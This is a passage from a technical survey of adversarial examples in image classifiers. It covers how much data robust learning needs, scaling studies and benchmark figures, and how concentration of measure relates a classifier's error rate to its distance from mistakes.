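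Grosse and colleagues also make a general argument that adversarial samples must differ from the training distribution, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. They overlook ordinary error. A classifier with a 1% error rate mislabels about one in a hundred inputs drawn from the training distribution itself. A batch made up entirely of these mistakes would differ statistically from a random batch because its inputs were selected for being mislabeled, even though each one would be natural.

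*GradID* (2025) notes that the data around adversarial samples often appear to have a higher local dimension than the data around natural inputs, as expected if adversarial samples have left a thin surface. Other work has shown that detectors based on such differences are unreliable as a defence, because attackers who take them into account can usually find adversarial samples that pass. The 2017 tests are therefore good evidence that most attacks of that time left the data distribution, but weaker evidence that an attack has to. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) points to a counterexample in which the data lie on two concentric spheres and an attack that never leaves the spheres still finds errors in regions where the data are dense.

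## How many more examples robust learning needs

Adversarial training supplies perturbed inputs that don't occur among ordinary photographs, but it can make them only from the examples it has. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked how many examples an algorithm needs to learn a classifier that stays accurate under attack. In the simplest case they studied, one example is enough for low ordinary error, but the number needed for low robust error grows with the number of input features.

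### One example or many

Their Gaussian model has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and d input features. The positive class is centred at θ, a vector of length √d, and the negative class is centred at −θ. Each input is its class centre plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each feature. The algorithm has to estimate θ. The noise can be large, with σ as high as a small constant times d^(1/4), whereas the coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1.

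An algorithm can estimate θ from a single labelled example (x, y) with the vector w = yx. To classify a new input, it multiplies each feature by the matching coordinate of w, adds the products, and returns the sign of the sum. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with high probability this classifier has an error rate of at most 1%.

A numerical example shows why such a crude estimate is good enough. Let d be 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 photograph, let every coordinate of θ be 1 or −1, and let σ be d^(1/4)/2, or about 3.72. The noise in each coordinate of w is almost four times the signal, and 39% of the coordinates have the wrong sign. For a new positive input, however, the signal adds up to 3,072 over all the features, while the noise in the products mostly cancels because it is positive about as often as negative. The total noise has a standard deviation of about 800, so fewer than one input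 in 10,000 gets a score with the wrong sign.

An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker shifts every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score, which reduces it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Here the average absolute weight is about 3.08, so a budget of 0.5 lowers the score by about 4,730, more than the whole signal. The natural noise in each feature is seven times as large as the attacker's shift, but it has no consistent direction. If d grows and σ stays at half of d^(1/4), the signal and the natural noise in the score both grow in proportion to d, while the attack's effect grows in proportion to d^(5/4).

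A classifier that used θ itself as its weights would lose only 1,536 from its score and stay more than seven standard deviations on the right side. So the correct label is still clear after the attack, and the irreducible error is practically zero. All of the vulnerability comes from estimating θ with too little data. Averaging yx over several examples reduces the noise in w, with these results for a typical training set:

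| Labelled examples | Ordinary error | Robust error (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | 98% |
| 2 | under 0.0001% | 75% |
| 4 | under 0.0001% | 14% |
| 7 | under 0.0001% | 0.5% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging is enough for robust learning once the number of examples reaches a constant times ε²√d, and that no algorithm succeeds with fewer than another constant times ε²√d/log d. For a fixed ε, and ignoring the constants, robust learning at d = 3,072 would need between about 7 (√d/log d) and 55 (√d) times as many examples as ordinary learning.

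The proof of the lower bound treats θ as random, with each coordinate following a standard normal distribution. Let z be the best estimate of θ after n examples. Given those examples, new positive inputs form a Gaussian cloud around z, and new negative inputs form an identical cloud around −z. If no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every positive input and add z to every negative one. Both clouds are then centred at zero, and no rule can distinguish them. With few examples and much noise, the coordinates of z are small enough for this to work. The log d appears because even the largest of the d coordinates must be within ε.

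With its constants included and the numbers used above, the lower bound is practically zero even for a single example, so it does not rule out an algorithm much better than averaging. It begins to rule out robust learning from one example only at about d = 150,000, the size of an ImageNet photograph. The result therefore describes how the number of examples needed grows, and the factor of 7 to 55 is not a forecast for CIFAR-10.

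The perturbation in the proof depends only on the training examples, so it works against every algorithm that uses them. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to the way adversarial samples transfer from one network to another. But the proof does not explain Szegedy and colleagues' finding that perturbations often fool a network trained on different images. In the numerical example, an attack on a classifier trained on one example would lower the score of a classifier trained on a different example by only about 325.

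### Training and test accuracy under attack

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in the image classifiers of 2018. They adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it correctly classified nearly all of its training photographs but only 47% of the test photographs, which was then the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, its test accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST, adversarial training gave a robust test accuracy of about 90%, close to the robust accuracy on the training set.

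The network's success on its training photographs is informative. It shows that the family of rules was rich enough to fit those 50,000 photographs robustly and that the search found such a fit. What failed was the step from the training photographs to new ones, as one would expect if estimation error were the main problem. (The fit doesn't prove that the family contains a rule that is robust on all photographs.)

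Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on different-sized subsets of three datasets and kept the best result for each size. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more examples than reaching it without an attack. The third dataset, SVHN, has more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers, enough to show ordinary accuracy levelling off well before robust accuracy did.

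### Nearly black-and-white data

The number of examples needed also depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, each feature is either 1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class with probability 1/2 + τ. If τ is about d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand budgets comparable to τ. Even with unlimited examples, they cannot withstand budgets above 3τ.

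Adding a small non-linear step before classification changes this. The algorithm rounds each feature to 1 if it is at least 0, and to −1 otherwise. An attacker with a budget of 0.9 can lower a feature from 1 to 0.1, but rounding restores it to 1. With this step, a single training example is enough for a robust error of at most 1% at every budget below 1.

A fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples that networks needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are close to black and white. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where most colour values lie between the extremes. A designer who knows what to build into a classifier can therefore replace a great deal of data. The lower bound for the Gaussian model rules out such a saving, but real photographs may not resemble that model.

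### Few examples in principle

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* argues that a shortage of data is probably not the general explanation. Its basic theorem assumes that a robust classifier exists and belongs to a known, finite list of candidates. The algorithm tests every candidate on the training set, counts the examples on which an attacker could make it fail, and keeps the candidate with the fewest. A candidate with a high robust error is unlikely to pass this test by luck, and the probability falls exponentially with the number of examples. The number of examples therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length of the list. If the best candidate has a robust error of δ, coming within δ′ of it takes a number of examples proportional to

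(δ + δ′)/δ′² × log(number of candidates).

A similar argument covers a continuous family of possible data distributions, which can be approximated with a finite list. The logarithm is then roughly the number of parameters that describe the family. If a neural network could generate the data, those parameters would be the network's weights.

This does not contradict the Gaussian result. The paper counts the Gaussian problem as essentially 2^d possible distributions, so its method needs a number of examples proportional to d, which is more than √d. "Few" here is relative to the exponential number of examples that can be needed to guarantee coverage of a data manifold. For an image generator with tens of millions of weights, the theorem could require tens of millions of examples, so it does not show that 50,000 photographs are enough. Testing every candidate may also take exponential time, in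 which case the obstacle is computation.

### Unlabelled and generated images

In the Gaussian model, most of the extra examples do not need labels. A classifier trained on one labelled example classifies nearly every ordinary input correctly, so it can label further inputs itself. Averaging over these gives a much better estimate of θ. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, prove that in this model a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to √d can supply the extra examples that robust learning needs beyond ordinary learning.

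Carmon and co-authors applied the idea to photographs in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Their CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, compared with 44.04% for a leading 2018 network trained without extra images. Both figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

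Later work used pictures from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. According to RobustBench, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang and co-authors, 2023) reached 70.69% robust accuracy with 50 million generated pictures. The networks in these comparisons also differ in size and training method. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the data by changing only the share of generated pictures. Robust accuracy rose from 56.9% with real photographs alone to 73.8% with 90% generated pictures, although the attack in this test used less computation than AutoAttack. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 77.2% to 94.4%, so much of the drop in ordinary accuracy that adversarial training usually causes may also be due to a lack of data.

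The generator behind these pictures had learned from CIFAR-10's training photographs, so the 50 million pictures contained no new observations. They did supply the generator's built-in assumptions about how images vary, and they made it harder for the classifier to memorise individual photographs. This is evidence that the original 50,000 photographs contained enough information to train a considerably more robust classifier than ordinary adversarial training had produced, and that part of the apparent shortage of data comes from training methods that don't use it fully.

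### The law of robustness

Fitting more data smoothly may also take a larger model. A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that causes it. A classifier with a small L is robust wherever its score is well away from the decision boundary. Under Bubeck and Sellke's (2021) law of robustness, as described in *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), a model needs at least on the order of nd parameters to fit n noisy examples in d dimensions while keeping L constant. Without the limit on L, about n parameters can be enough.

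The law follows from counting functions. On the high-dimensional distributions covered by the theorem, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. The chance that a given smooth function matches the noise in n labels is therefore about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L².

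For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. If only the 20 or so dimensions of the data manifold matter, nd is 1 million. The 2023 network trained on generated images has 267 million parameters, more than either figure. But the law gives only a necessary condition, so the output of a model with enough parameters can still change steeply between inputs. The law also applies only to models that fit noisy labels, so a model that doesn't fit the noise can be smooth with far fewer parameters.

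The law also concerns the fit to the training examples, while robust error concerns new inputs. More and colleagues provide a link between the two, using squared error instead of a count of wrong answers. Let v be the variance of the noise in the labels, t the model's mean squared error on the training set, and ρ the attacker's ℓ2 budget. An attack changes the model's output by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most (√t + Lρ)². On new inputs, no model can have an expected error below v. The error under attack is therefore higher on new inputs than on the training set by at least

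v − (√t + Lρ)².

Suppose the labels are −1 and +1 and one in twenty is an exception, as in the packing plant, so v = 0.19. A model that fits every training label exactly, with Lρ = 0.1, has a gap of at least 0.18. Without an attack, the same formula gives a bound of 0.19. The bound therefore measures how far the model has overfitted the noise, not what the attack adds.

More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower bound on L that grows like n^(1/d), the same rate found in earlier work that did not consider attacks. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.0035, and even for d = 20 it is only 1.7, so the bound hardly grows with n at this scale. For models with small errors, the bound also depends on the attacker's budget. They connect the two problems mathematically but do not estimate how many examples a robust image classifier needs.

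### What scaling studies predict

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 improves with more data and larger networks. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. For pictures statistically identical to real ones, their formula is

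loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures, and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. They estimated the constants from their training runs.

More data reduces only the middle term, so the loss of a fixed-size network levels off at A/N^α + E. Growing N and D at about the same rate uses computing power efficiently. The loss also depends on the quality of the pictures. In one version of the fit, E is 0.48 for perfect pictures and 0.56 for those from one of the better generators, so even unlimited pictures from that generator would leave a higher loss.

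The formula predicts a robust accuracy of about 90% with perfect pictures and no limit on data or network size. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 73.71%, using 300 million distinct generated pictures and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, up to a billion times as many. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

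To find out why the limit was below 100%, three team members labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that this network had misclassified, and on average got about 64% right. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their accuracy would have been 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted limit. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into a different one. The benchmark counts these as the classifier's mistakes, although they are not strictly adversarial samples because their correct label has changed. Leaving them out raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

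The agreement between the two 90% figures may be partly luck. The predicted limit extrapolates far beyond any trained network, and three researchers are a very small sample. The attack also targeted the network, so the test does not show how well people would handle an attack designed to fool them. The invalid pictures are firmer evidence because anyone can look at them. They show that some of the measured robust error comes from the fixed budget, and no amount of data would remove it.

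Studies of other models and attacks also report benefits from scale. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the average success rate of attacks on image models fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker attacks than a search for the worst change within a small size limit. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which includes experiments on spam classifiers, cites a finding that larger models need fewer examples for adversarial training, although each round takes more compute. Its own results depended heavily on the attack used in training. After training against a weak attack that used random tokens (pieces of words), no model of any size reduced a stronger attack's success rate to 10%.

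### Current robust accuracy

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed even as the training sets have grown. RobustBench gives these figures for four of the networks mentioned so far:

| Year | Images added to the 50,000 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated pictures | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated pictures | 73.71% |

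*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 network in first place. Wu and colleagues report a higher figure of 74.97% for a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on generated pictures for five times as long as their standard schedule. MeanSparse, a modified version of the 2024 network, scores 75.28% against AutoAttack but 73.10% against an attack adapted to the modification, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence of greater robustness.

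On ImageNet, Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the best network in the ranking has a robust accuracy of 62.12% for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Its ordinary accuracy is 78.80%, 12.2 points below that of the best undefended network. The robust network also uses MeanSparse, and Bunzel gives only the AutoAttack figure. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a very large vision transformer on a web-scale image collection and report a robust accuracy of 71.0% and an ordinary accuracy of 83.9%. They say it beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. Because both the network and the dataset were unusually large, the result does not show how much the data alone contributed.

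Extra data has removed much of the robust error on CIFAR-10, but data alone is unlikely to remove the rest. Increasing the number of generated images from 50 million to 300 million and using a larger network added only three points of robust accuracy, and the fitted curves predict even slower gains beyond that. Those curves describe particular networks and one training method. A better method could change both the rate of improvement and the limit, as the thresholding layer did for small training sets on MNIST.

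## How a small error rate can put a mistake near almost every input

More training data lowers a classifier's error rate but rarely brings it to zero on real problems. The location of the remaining errors affects how much they help an attacker. In the earlier example on a scale from 0 to 1, a 1% error rate did little harm when the errors formed one block but left every reading vulnerable when they were scattered. In hundreds of dimensions the arrangement can matter much less, because for some distributions even a single block of errors lies close to almost every input.

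### Distances on a high-dimensional sphere

The height of a random point on a globe of radius 1, measured from the plane of the equator, is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The point is therefore within 0.115 of the plane only about 12% of the time. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, it is that close about 99% of the time. The height is one of the point's 500 coordinates, whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. In n dimensions, when n is large, the height approximately follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n. Any point can serve as the north pole, so nearly the whole sphere lies close to whichever equator we choose.

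In many high-dimensional distributions, almost all points lie close to any set of non-negligible probability. This property is called concentration of measure. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, and its errors form a cap around the north pole. The height of a random point is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, so the highest 1% of points start at a height of about 2.33/√500, or 0.104. A typical point has a height near 0, so it is about 0.1 from an error.

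That distance is short on this sphere, where two random points are usually about √2, or 1.41, apart. This is because the squared distance between two points x and y of length 1 is 2 − 2x·y, and x·y, the height of one point when the other is the pole, is usually close to 0. On the globe, by contrast, a cap with 1% of the area begins at a height of 0.98 and is 1.27 away from a point on the equator.

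The cap is also the best case. An isoperimetric theorem states which shape of a given size has the least boundary; in the plane, for example, it is the circle. On the sphere, the corresponding theorem says that a cap gains the least probability when one adds all the points within some distance of it. No other error set with the same probability is farther from the average point. The error rate alone therefore sets an upper limit on that distance. In 500 dimensions, the limits are:

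| Error rate | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.31 |

Increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.31 requires reducing the error rate by a factor of ten billion. If the error rate stays at 1% and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.2, the robust error is at least 98%, wherever the classifier's mistakes lie.

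### The concentric-spheres experiment

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer et al., 2018) proves this limit and tests how close trained networks come to it. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The label depends only on distance from the centre, so the irreducible error is zero. The attack moves a point in small steps that raise the classifier's loss and rescales it to its original length after each step, so the point stays on its own sphere and its correct label doesn't change.

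The first network was an ordinary one with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points, yet the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. With an error rate of one in 10 million, the average distance to the nearest error could be at most about 0.23. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors, although it could have missed some.

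To compare distance with error rate, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. The training sets had 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 points, or an unlimited supply of new ones. During training, they repeatedly measured each network's error rate on a million points and the average distance from 100 points to an error found by an attack. Networks with at least 10,000 training points eventually became so accurate that a million test points were too few to measure their error rate. While the error rates were still measurable, the distances for all three designs were close to the theoretical maximum. The attack doesn't always find the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter. Still, the result suggests that these networks' errors were about as far from the data as their error rates allowed.

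One of the designs can solve the problem perfectly. The "quadratic network" squares the values in its hidden layer, and after a rotation of the coordinates it places a point z on the outer sphere when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1.

The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if and only if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. When trained on 50 million points, it met this condition and had no adversarial samples. When trained on one million, it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range (the paper gives 325 in one place and 394 in another).

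A network can be this accurate with the wrong coefficients because a random point's squared length is spread roughly evenly over the 500 directions, so only the average coefficient matters. Suppose half the coefficients are 1.1 and the other half are 0.5. All of them are out of range, but their average, 0.8, is within it. A point on the inner sphere is misclassified only if more than 83% of its squared length lies in the first 250 directions. For a random point, the chance of this is below 10⁻³⁰. An attacker can cause this error by moving a typical point a distance of 0.36, about a quarter of the distance between two random points.

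On this problem, a shortage of data can cause adversarial samples that enough data can remove. The model also matters, since the ordinary network still had errors after training on the same 50 million points. The training objective matters too. When Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network from a state with no errors, further training lowered its average loss, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. This is possible because the average loss can fall even while the boundary moves across a few extremely rare points.

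### Errors in noisy images

Noisy copies of a photograph have a distribution as well understood as that of points on a sphere, although photographs themselves do not lie on one. Each copy is made by adding an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to each of the photograph's n colour values. The noise vector has a length of about σ√n, but its component along any fixed direction is only about σ.

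Suppose the decision boundary near the photograph is flat, so the errors fill the half-space on its far side. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause a mistake. If the boundary is at distance d, a noisy copy crosses it with probability 1 − Φ(d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 0.1 and errors on 1% of the noisy copies, d = 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.233. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, a common size in ImageNet experiments, the noise has a length of about 38.8. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 167 times as far from the clean photograph as the nearest mistake is.

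If the boundary is not flat, the clean photograph may not be within 0.233 of an error. For example, a classifier could be wrong only on images more than 38.96 away from the photograph. About 1% of the noisy copies would be that far away, but the clean photograph would have no error near it. The isoperimetric theorem for Gaussian noise instead guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.233 of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. The median copy is that far away only if the error set is a half-space. In the example above, the median copy is 0.16 from an error.

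Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested both relationships on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used an attack to search for the error nearest the clean image. Most results lay close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther from the clean images than predicted.

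For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 caused the classifier to label the image "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, where the classifier labeled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur. With a flat boundary that close, the classifier would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri". The flat-boundary prediction is therefore a better guide to typical distances than to the distance for a single image and wrong label.

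Ford and colleagues also attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. For all five networks they studied, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error was close to the isoperimetric limit. Any training method that moves errors farther from noisy images must therefore make the classifier more accurate on those images. Adversarial training improved this accuracy, but several published defences that attackers had already defeated did not.

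High accuracy on noisy images is hard to achieve. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images with σ = 0.15 was right about only 77.5% of noisy test images, while an ordinary network was right about 95% of clean ones. The first network was right about 99.9% of its noisy training images, and the gap between its training and test accuracy suggests that finite data are part of the cause, as they are for robust accuracy.

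In these results, the distance to the nearest mistake follows from the classifier's error rate on noisy copies of photographs. The ordinary error rate doesn't determine that distance, because clean photographs almost never contain such noise. A classifier can have a low ordinary error rate and still be wrong on 1% of noisy copies.

### Why random noise often finds nothing

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion: networks that attackers can easily fool are remarkably stable under large random noise. They trained CIFAR-10 networks to separate pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and attacked each image. About 90% of the test images were vulnerable. For each of these they drew 2,000 random perturbations with lengths up to a chosen multiple of the successful attack's,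 and counted the image as affected if even one perturbation caused a mistake. The figures for CIFAR-10 are medians over pairs of classes:

| Maximum length of the noise, relative to the attack | CIFAR-10 images affected | ImageNet images affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% | not tested |
| 5 times | 2.57% | not tested |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 1.4% to 2.5% |

Their explanation also starts from a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance ε and the noise is spread evenly over a ball of radius δ, the chance that one random perturbation crosses it is at most

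½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072 and δ ten times ε, this is about one in 10 million. Random testing would need millions of noisy copies of each image to detect a boundary that a gradient attack finds in a few steps.

The two studies are consistent on this point because they used very different amounts of noise. For a flat boundary, noise must be about √n/2.33 times as long as the shortest successful attack to cause errors 1% of the time. That is 24 times for CIFAR-10 and 167 times for ImageNet photographs of the usual size, but Sutton and colleagues stopped at 10 times. Frequent errors in strong noise are therefore evidence that a mistake is close to the clean image, but finding no errors in moderate noise is very weak evidence that there are no mistakes nearby.

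Random noise succeeded much more often in the CIFAR-10 experiment than a flat boundary would predict. If each perturbation had a one in 10 million chance of succeeding, 2,000 perturbations should affect at most about one image in 5,000, but they affected 40% of the images. One likely reason is that the attack moved each image along a single direction and missed closer errors in other directions. If the nearest error were at 63% of the distance the attack found, 2,000 perturbations would affect about 40% of the images. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

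The studies disagree about whether training with random noise makes networks more robust to attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it helped moderately, though less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found that training with even large random perturbations did not significantly reduce vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy. The two studies used different networks and noise, so neither settles the question, but both support adversarial training over random noise as a defence.

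### What the general theorems assume

Several theorems extend the argument beyond spheres and Gaussian noise, each with its own assumption about the data distribution. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) proves the most general one, which assumes only that the distribution is concentrated. The paper studies distributions called normal Lévy families. In these distributions, if a set has at least half the probability, then the set of all inputs within distance b of it has a probability of at least 1 − k₁exp(−k₂b²/n). Here k₁ and k₂ are constants, and distances are scaled so that a typical input has a length of about n.

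The proof applies this property twice. If more than half of all inputs were farther than b from the error set, then by concentration almost every input would be within b of that half. No error is that close to it, so the error set would have to be tiny. If the error rate is larger than that, at least half of all inputs must be within b of an error. Applying concentration again to this half shows that almost all inputs are within 2b of an error.

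One example in the paper is data with n independent features, where the distance between two inputs is the number of features that differ. If the error rate is at least some fixed fraction, an attacker can cause an error on almost any input by changing on the order of √n features. With 10,000 features, that is on the order of a hundred. But the colour values in a photograph are far from independent, and the paper does not establish whether images are concentrated.

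Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, assume instead that no class is too densely packed. Their images lie in a cube in which every colour value runs from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest density of a class anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the cube, then a random image from the class is already misclassified, or an ℓ2 change of at most ε can give it another label, with a probability of at least

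1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. That is small compared with the diagonal of the 3,072-dimensional cube, which is 55.

Real photographs are far from evenly spread. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74, and the theorem gives a guarantee at that length only if U is below about 2 billion. By the earlier count, with ten steps per dimension, a 20-dimensional data manifold passes through only 10²⁰ of the cube's 10³⁰⁷² cells, which would make U at least 10³⁰⁵². The guarantee would then cover only changes of length 33 or more. Two random points in the cube are only about 23 apart, so a change that large could turn the picture into a completely different one.

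Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged MNIST digits to show that extra dimensions alone don't make a problem harder. They replaced each pixel with a square block of identical pixels and proved that the limit on robustness, the ℓ2 change needed to fool every possible classifier, grows in proportion to the images' side length. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool as the digits grew, which must be a fault of the training, while adversarially trained networks followed the theorem closely. Networks for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than networks for digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although the two kinds of image have almost the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial samples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data and the attacker.

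*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) assumes that the distribution of inputs in a class satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. Under this inequality, turning that distribution into another one requires moving the inputs a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2D), where σ is the "natural noise level" of the class and D is the relative entropy, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. Gaussian distributions satisfy the inequality, as do uniform distributions on spheres and any distribution produced by applying a smooth enough function to samples from these.

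The link to errors is short. Let the second distribution be the same class restricted to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the error rate on the class is r, then D is ln(1/r), so one can move all the inputs into the error set over an average distance of at most

σ√(2 ln(1/r)).

For an error rate of 1%, this critical distance is about 3σ. Dohmatob shows that beyond it, robust accuracy falls at least as fast as the tail of a normal distribution. The result is weaker for images because σ must be large enough for the direction in which the class varies most. If photographs vary greatly along a few directions and little along the others, 3σ can be much larger than any reasonable perturbation budget.

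Dohmatob also gives a version for ℓ∞ attacks, in which the critical change per feature shrinks as 1/√p, where p is the number of features, but it can't hold for every error set. If the features are independent standard normal variables and the classifier errs whenever the first one exceeds 1.64, an attacker has to raise that feature by about 1.64 for a typical input, however many other features there are. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, derive the exact minimum robust error for such data. With 784 features, a 5% error rate and an attacker who can change each feature by up to one standard deviation, it can be as low as 26%.

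### How concentrated are real images?

In a first check on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found the direction in which the digits vary most and took the 1% of images farthest along it as a hypothetical error set. Digits were on average 6.59 away from this set, but 1.3 away from the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate. A low error rate on MNIST therefore does not require mistakes to be as close as they are in practice.

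Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this check into a general method. Among sets of inputs with at least a given probability, they search for the one whose probability grows least when it is expanded to include everything within the attacker's reach. Searching over all possible sets would overfit the available images, so they use simple shapes, such as everything outside a group of boxes, and measure the result on held-out images. Prescott and colleagues later searched over half-spaces, which worked much better. On artificial Gaussian data, their method found a set whose expanded version had a probability of 84.18%, compared with the true minimum of 84.13%.

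The table compares the sets from both searches with an adversarially trained network by Madry and co-authors. Perturbations are limited to an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: set found with boxes (2019) | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10: set found with half-spaces (2021) | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10: trained network | 12.7% | 53.0% |
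| MNIST: set found with boxes (2019) | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| MNIST: set found with half-spaces (2021) | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| MNIST: trained network | 1.2% | 10.7% |

When the 2019 search required an ordinary error similar to the CIFAR-10 network's, it found a set with a robust error of 29%. If that were the true minimum, concentration would account for more than half of the network's robust error. The results with half-spaces show that the boxes greatly overestimated the minimum. On CIFAR-10, an error rate of about 5% forces a robust error of at most about 6%, so concentration adds roughly one percentage point. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration isn't an important cause of vulnerability on these datasets.

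This is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary error makes adversarial samples inevitable for photographs. It is weaker evidence about the classifiers that training produces, because no learning algorithm is likely to make its mistakes in exactly such a half-space. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two Gaussian classes on either side of a boundary. The hardest error set to reach lies far behind one of the classes, where every sensible rule gives the right answer, while real classifiers mostly err near the boundary.

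Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to sets of images that people find hard to label. They used a dataset in which many people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and defined an image's label uncertainty as 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If the official label is "cat" and 90% of people choose "cat" while 8% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.18. The average uncertainty was below 0.1 for all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust networks misclassified.

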